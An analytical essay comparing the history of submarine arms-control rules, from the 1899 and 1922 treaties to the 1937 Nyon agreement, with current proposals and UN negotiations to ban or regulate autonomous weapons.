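Scharre and Lamberth suggest that arms control for submarines might have succeeded "had states attempted to ban these weapons entirely". But some states did try to ban them entirely, in 1899, in 1921–22 and, as Watts describes, at the London conference of 1930. In London, Britain again asked for a ban, partly on humanitarian grounds and partly to protect its large surface fleet. This time the United States supported it, but other countries, especially Japan, did not. Britain then fell back on the rules drafted at Washington,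 and the conference adopted a version of them.

So the complicated rule existed because states had refused the simple one, which is a serious problem for the counterfactual. "No submarines" was easy to understand, and states could see exactly what they would lose. The 1936 Protocol was easier to sign because a country could keep its submarines and put off the argument about what counted as a merchant vessel. Some of the vagueness that made the rule hard to keep may also have made agreement possible.

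Germany was the one country under a complete ban. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to build or acquire any submarine, even for commercial purposes. The German navy kept its designers in practice through a company in the Netherlands, and in 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines again. The ban was unambiguous and lasted about sixteen years. But it isn't a fair test of Scharre's idea, because the victors imposed it while keeping their own submarines, so there was no reciprocity.

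A complete ban might have worked better than the rules if all the naval powers had accepted it. Submarines take a long time to build and their crews take a long time to train, so a country that had none at the start of a war couldn't have begun an unrestricted campaign just by ordering one. This is a stronger argument for a complete ban than the one about focal points, and it doesn't depend on enemies guessing each other's intentions. But countries would have had to give up their submarines in peacetime, and the countries that wanted them most refused.

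### What counts as failure

All these explanations assume that the submarine rules failed. The rules did fail to protect merchant ships in the world wars, but they had one success in between.

In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, unidentified submarines began attacking merchant ships in the Mediterranean, including ships from countries that were not in the war. Most were Italian submarines helping Franco's side. In September, Britain, France and seven other states met at Nyon, Switzerland. They declared that the attacks broke the 1930 rules and should be treated as piracy, and they agreed to hunt down and, if possible, destroy any submarine that attacked a non-Spanish merchant ship in this way. British and French warships did most of the patrolling. The attacks stopped, apart from a few incidents.

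The rule at Nyon was the same one that collapsed two years later, including its undefined term and awkward procedure, but the situation was different. Italy was not fighting for its survival, did not want a war with Britain and France, and could stop the attacks without admitting to them. The two strongest navies in the area were also ready to sink the offenders. The case shows that a complicated rule can work if breaking it brings little benefit and a high risk. However, it was an easy test of the rule's clarity, because nobody could seriously claim that the neutral freighters were warships.

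Lawyers still disagree about how much of the rule is left. Watts thinks submarines now operate under few, if any, rules beyond those that apply to all weapons. Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*, a 2025 article on submarines and the law of war, calls the law underdeveloped, but quotes the US Defense Department's manual as saying that submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships. Watts overstates the case when he writes that no major naval power adhered to the 1936 Protocol. Germany took six weeks to abandon it for enemy merchant ships, and Britain took longer.

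Recent work on early weapons rules goes further and argues that even a failed rule can be valuable, because later rules build on it. In the best example, a group of mostly European states banned small exploding projectiles in 1868. When Britain later developed the dum-dum bullet, which expanded in the body without exploding, other governments argued that it violated the same principle and banned it in 1899. Britain objected at first but had accepted the ban by 1907.

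City bombing is a harder case and a closer parallel to submarine warfare. The 1923 draft code never became a treaty and did not prevent the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But the League of Nations cited it when condemning the bombing of civilians in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated it as customary law when ruling on the atomic bombings. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land targets.

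This argument is a useful correction to judging a rule by a single war, but it is hard to disprove. Almost any failed rule can be called the foundation of a later one if enough time passes, and more than fifty years passed between the draft code and the treaty. For submarines the wait has been longer and has produced less. Governments have made no new treaty on submarine attacks against merchant ships since the Nyon agreement of 1937, and no navy has used submarines for a long campaign against trade since 1945, so nobody knows whether the old rule would restrain one.

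## What the submarine precedent implies for autonomous weapons

At the end of *Army of None*, Scharre describes four ways states could limit autonomous weapons. They could ban fully autonomous weapons, ban autonomous weapons that target people, agree on non-binding rules for encounters between robots, or adopt a general principle about human judgment. He is pessimistic about the first, more hopeful about the second, and sees more modest roles for the other two.

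### A ban on fully autonomous weapons

When Scharre wrote, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, was calling for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. More than thirty countries already had defensive systems that can fire on incoming missiles on their own while a person supervises and can intervene. A ban would need a definition that excluded these systems. Scharre thinks distinguishing "offensive" from "defensive" weapons would not work, because states would have banned offensive weapons long ago if they could agree on which ones those were. He suggests distinguishing mobile systems from fixed ones, which stay in one place or are mounted on a vehicle with people inside.

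Missiles are harder to classify. The American HARM and the Israeli Harpy both home in on enemy radars, but the HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can circle for two and a half hours searching for a target. Scharre counts only the Harpy as fully autonomous, yet his suggested ban would permit it, because a weapon that destroys itself can't go out on patrol. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore allow some of them, which makes it a less simple rule than it sounds.

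The ban does no better on Scharre's other conditions. Six countries were developing stealth drones for areas where the enemy might jam their radio links, and a drone that can attack without a link would be valuable there. Few people would be horrified by a machine that destroys a radar. Other states also couldn't tell from the wreckage whether a human had approved the attack. A remotely controlled drone might need only a software patch to become autonomous, and once a war begins, he writes, "history suggests that nations will flip the switch, and quickly".

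The American order of December 1941 is a good historical match, since US submarines needed no new equipment to start ignoring the London Protocol.

This is also a problem for Scharre's general advice that complete bans work better than restrictions on use. A complete ban on submarines would have taken away the boats and their crews, whereas armies under a complete ban on autonomous weapons would keep large fleets of armed drones and promise not to let them choose their own targets. In practice, that ban would be a restriction on use, like the submarine rules.

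### A ban on weapons that target people

Scharre thinks states could more easily keep to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies had no equivalent of homing missiles for use against individuals, so there was little to exempt. He also considers these weapons more horrible. Soldiers can climb out of a tank if a malfunctioning weapon is hunting tanks, but they can't stop being human if it is hunting people. Anyone who wanted to massacre civilians would also find a weapon that targets people useful. He expects public revulsion to help a ban, but that is still a guess. A survey of 1,046 Americans measured aversion to different types of weapon but did not test autonomous weapons.

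He also thinks armies would lose little. They need machines to shoot down fast missiles, but a sentry gun gains only about half a second by firing without human permission. Jamming matters most early in a war, when armies are mainly attacking radars, aircraft and ships. Governments still couldn't check that a rival's robots had no hidden mode for hunting people, though a factory making such weapons in large numbers would be hard to hide.

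The claim about military utility is less convincing now. In Ukraine, both armies use small drones to chase individual soldiers, and both jam the links that guide the other side's drones. A drone that could finish such an attack on its own would be very useful to either army. States would therefore give up more by keeping the ban than Scharre expected, though the weapon is just as horrible.

The closest submarine rule is Article 4 of the 1922 treaty, which also based its limits on the type of target. Scharre likes the slogan "let machines target machines", which he adapts from the Navy engineer John Canning, but many military machines have people in them. A weapon allowed to attack army trucks will kill the soldiers inside, and it may not be able to tell those trucks from civilian ones. Armed freighters caused submarine captains the same kind of trouble. The Mine Ban Treaty's exemption for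 anti-vehicle mines leaves a similar gap, which its members have tolerated.

### Rules for a crisis and a principle for everything else

The third option is a voluntary code of conduct. Scharre's example rules are that robotic vehicles should fire only if fired upon, and should keep any return fire limited and proportionate. He says the code would probably collapse in war, as the submarine rules did, but he accepts this because the code is meant to keep a crisis from turning into a war by accident. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that if a machine does something surprising near another country's forces, that country may not know whether anyone intended it. People can follow a vague order to defend themselves without starting a war, but he is not confident that software can.

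The submarine record is a little more encouraging here than Scharre suggests. The Nyon agreement of 1937 restrained submarines when the countries involved were not at war with each other, although British and French warships were there to enforce it.

But in the First World War, Britain gave a "do not fire unless fired upon" assurance about its armed merchant ships while secretly allowing them to fire first. A government could likewise publish one rule for its robots and program them with another, and its rivals might not find out until the first clash.

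The fourth option is a principle that humans must exercise judgment over the use of force. Scharre starts from the Pentagon's law of war manual, which says that the law binds people, not weapons. If so, someone has to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to decide whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be limited in where it goes, how long it operates and what it attacks, because otherwise the facts may change after the decision.

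This principle doesn't draw a clear line. Scharre complains that "meaningful human control", a popular phrase for the same idea, is hopelessly vague. But he doesn't expect enemies to coordinate on the principle during a battle. He compares it to proportionality, which doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are too many but still gives people a standard for judging an attack. States could use the principle in the same way to judge new weapons as the technology changes.

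### Where the comparison holds

In their 2022 paper, Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of the submarine rules mainly to a lack of capacity to comply, which applies to autonomous weapons better than the explanation that the rules were too complicated. A submarine lost its concealment when it surfaced to stop and search a ship, much as a drone that has to wait for human approval loses its ability to attack when the enemy is jamming its communications. Either can still obey by letting the target go, but it then loses much of its value in the conditions it was built for. Scharre's chapter does not draw this parallel, so it is an inference from the history.

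In some ways, the rule is easier to obey with drones than it was with submarines. A drone has nobody aboard, so obeying may mean losing a target or a machine, whereas a U-boat captain who obeyed risked his crew. Engineers can also make obeying easier with drones, but they could not have refitted a submarine to hold the crew of every ship it sank. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. With many missiles, a person chooses the target before launch and the missile needs no link afterwards.

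Autonomous weapons are much harder to define than submarines were in 1921, when every delegate knew what one was. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a spectrum that depends on the technology and on how people choose to use it. Some people use "autonomous weapon" for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS, and others for a machine that decides whom to kill and when. A public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about that difference. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the US government's own policy has the same problem and proposes updating the Pentagon's definitions.

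Violations would also be harder to detect. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre contrasted software with submarines while discussing human control of nuclear weapons. He said a navy can hide where a submarine is but can't easily hide that it exists, because it has to come into port. Whether a human is in control depends on software and procedures that no government will let its rivals inspect.

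Hidden violations may not destroy a rule faster than visible ones. The submarine rules collapsed even though everybody could see that ships were sinking. The sinking of the *Athenia* even helped to bring the rules down, because Britain treated it as deliberate. A secret violation doesn't provoke reprisals in this way. But reciprocal restraint requires each side to believe that the other is complying, and with drones neither side could prove that it was.

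### What has happened in war

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far on whether armies will use autonomous weapons, and they have been slower to do so than Scharre predicted in 2018. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on the front lines and that people were still controlling most of them remotely. He expects isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, and perhaps wider use in fifteen to twenty.

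Scharre now attributes much of the delay to the armed forces, which struggle to buy new technology and work out how to use it. Service members are also attached to their jobs. The US Air Force has its drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in a mock cockpit, while the Army, which cares less about pilots, automated take-off and landing earlier on much the same aircraft. This explanation is close to Legro's argument about organisational culture and is largely missing from Scharre's 2018 prediction.

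Scharre's view of the pressures has changed less. He still says what works on the battlefield will decide the matter. In an earlier Carnegie Council interview, after visiting Ukraine, he described companies there developing autonomy in response to jamming.

Scharre sounds less strict about verification in a later interview than in *Army of None*. In the book he called transparency essential, but in the interview he said a state can do without proof that other states are complying if it would follow the rule anyway. He was talking about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which a government may want to do whatever its rivals decide. A country losing a drone war would find it harder to do without that proof.

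Reports from 2026 suggest that the change is still gradual. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the cheap drones now reshaping the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East as semi-autonomous. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that in a few places armies have already used drones that can strike independently, but that nobody has introduced them widely.

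If an army has not used autonomous weapons, that is weak evidence of restraint. Many armies may simply be waiting for software that lets a drone reliably find the right target. U-boat crews in 1939, by contrast, could already sink a freighter without warning, so only their orders held them back.

### Stigma and the two-tier treaty

Campaigners for a treaty don't think every country has to join. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told Scharre that a comprehensive prohibition would create a stigma that would affect even governments that had not signed. Scharre accepts that stigma can help but points out that dictators still use chemical weapons. Many opponents of a ban fear that it would disarm only the law-abiding states.

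The submarine case supports Scharre on stigma. The United States went to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, but adopted it in 1941. Stigma had more effect on land mines, but mostly in countries that could manage without them.

Goose also thought it unwise to begin a campaign by defining the weapon, because the conversation would immediately turn to exceptions. The negotiators on land mines and cluster munitions left their definitions until the end. Scharre replies that those negotiators already had a common understanding of what a land mine or a cluster munition was. At Washington, Elihu Root mistakenly thought there was a similar common understanding of what a merchant ship was.

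Many advocates now want a two-tier treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a version of this in 2021. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit targets, area, duration and use near civilians, and require human supervision.

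The submarine precedent mainly casts doubt on the second tier, whose rules allow autonomous weapons on conditions that someone has to meet in battle. Jamming makes one of those conditions, supervision, especially hard to meet. In 2018 Scharre praised the campaigners for rejecting one arrangement of this kind, which would have allowed autonomous weapons in places without civilians, such as under the sea, but not in towns. The first tier could fail too, since an army that obeyed the ban on targeting people would still own drones capable of targeting them.

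Governments could apply some regulations to autonomous weapons long before a war. They could test whether a weapon behaves predictably, or require it to record who approved each attack. Officials could check compliance in peacetime, much as they can count the submunitions in a shell. The submarine rules included no requirements that could be checked this way.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Many states support a treaty, but the talks take place in the CCW, where any member can block a decision. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Five voted against it, including the United States and Russia.

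On 5 September 2026, a CCW expert group finished three years of work on the possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch reports that the text describes what autonomous weapons are, affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply with it. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening the text. The final version does not mention design and development, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. If the submarine record is a guide, cutting these was a mistake, because they were the parts that governments could have checked in peacetime. The remaining provisions depend more on what soldiers do in battle.

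By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of CCW members (70). Midway through the Review Conference that opened on 16 November, Stop Killer Robots' count had risen to 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year, and a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes how the conference weakened the text. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and ninety minutes later both were gone. States instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument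 by consensus, with a target date of 2028. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the instrument may carry no legal obligations.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold says the United States also worked to weaken the text in September and November. The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, though the Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of rules on how the Pentagon may use AI and autonomous weapons.

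China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But in 2022 it defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by banning it.

States that want binding rules can still negotiate them outside the CCW, as they did for land mines, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

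The interests are almost the reverse of those in 1921, when Britain, which had the strongest navy, wanted to abolish submarines and weaker naval powers wanted to keep them. When Scharre listed the 22 governments that supported a ban on autonomous weapons, none was a major military power. He thought most of them wanted to constrain stronger states, but that they might be misjudging their own interests. Protecting a radio link from jamming is harder than building a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own, so autonomy may eventually help the weak more than the strong, as submarines did. If that happens, the great powers may come to want a ban, as Britain did, while weaker states lose interest in one.
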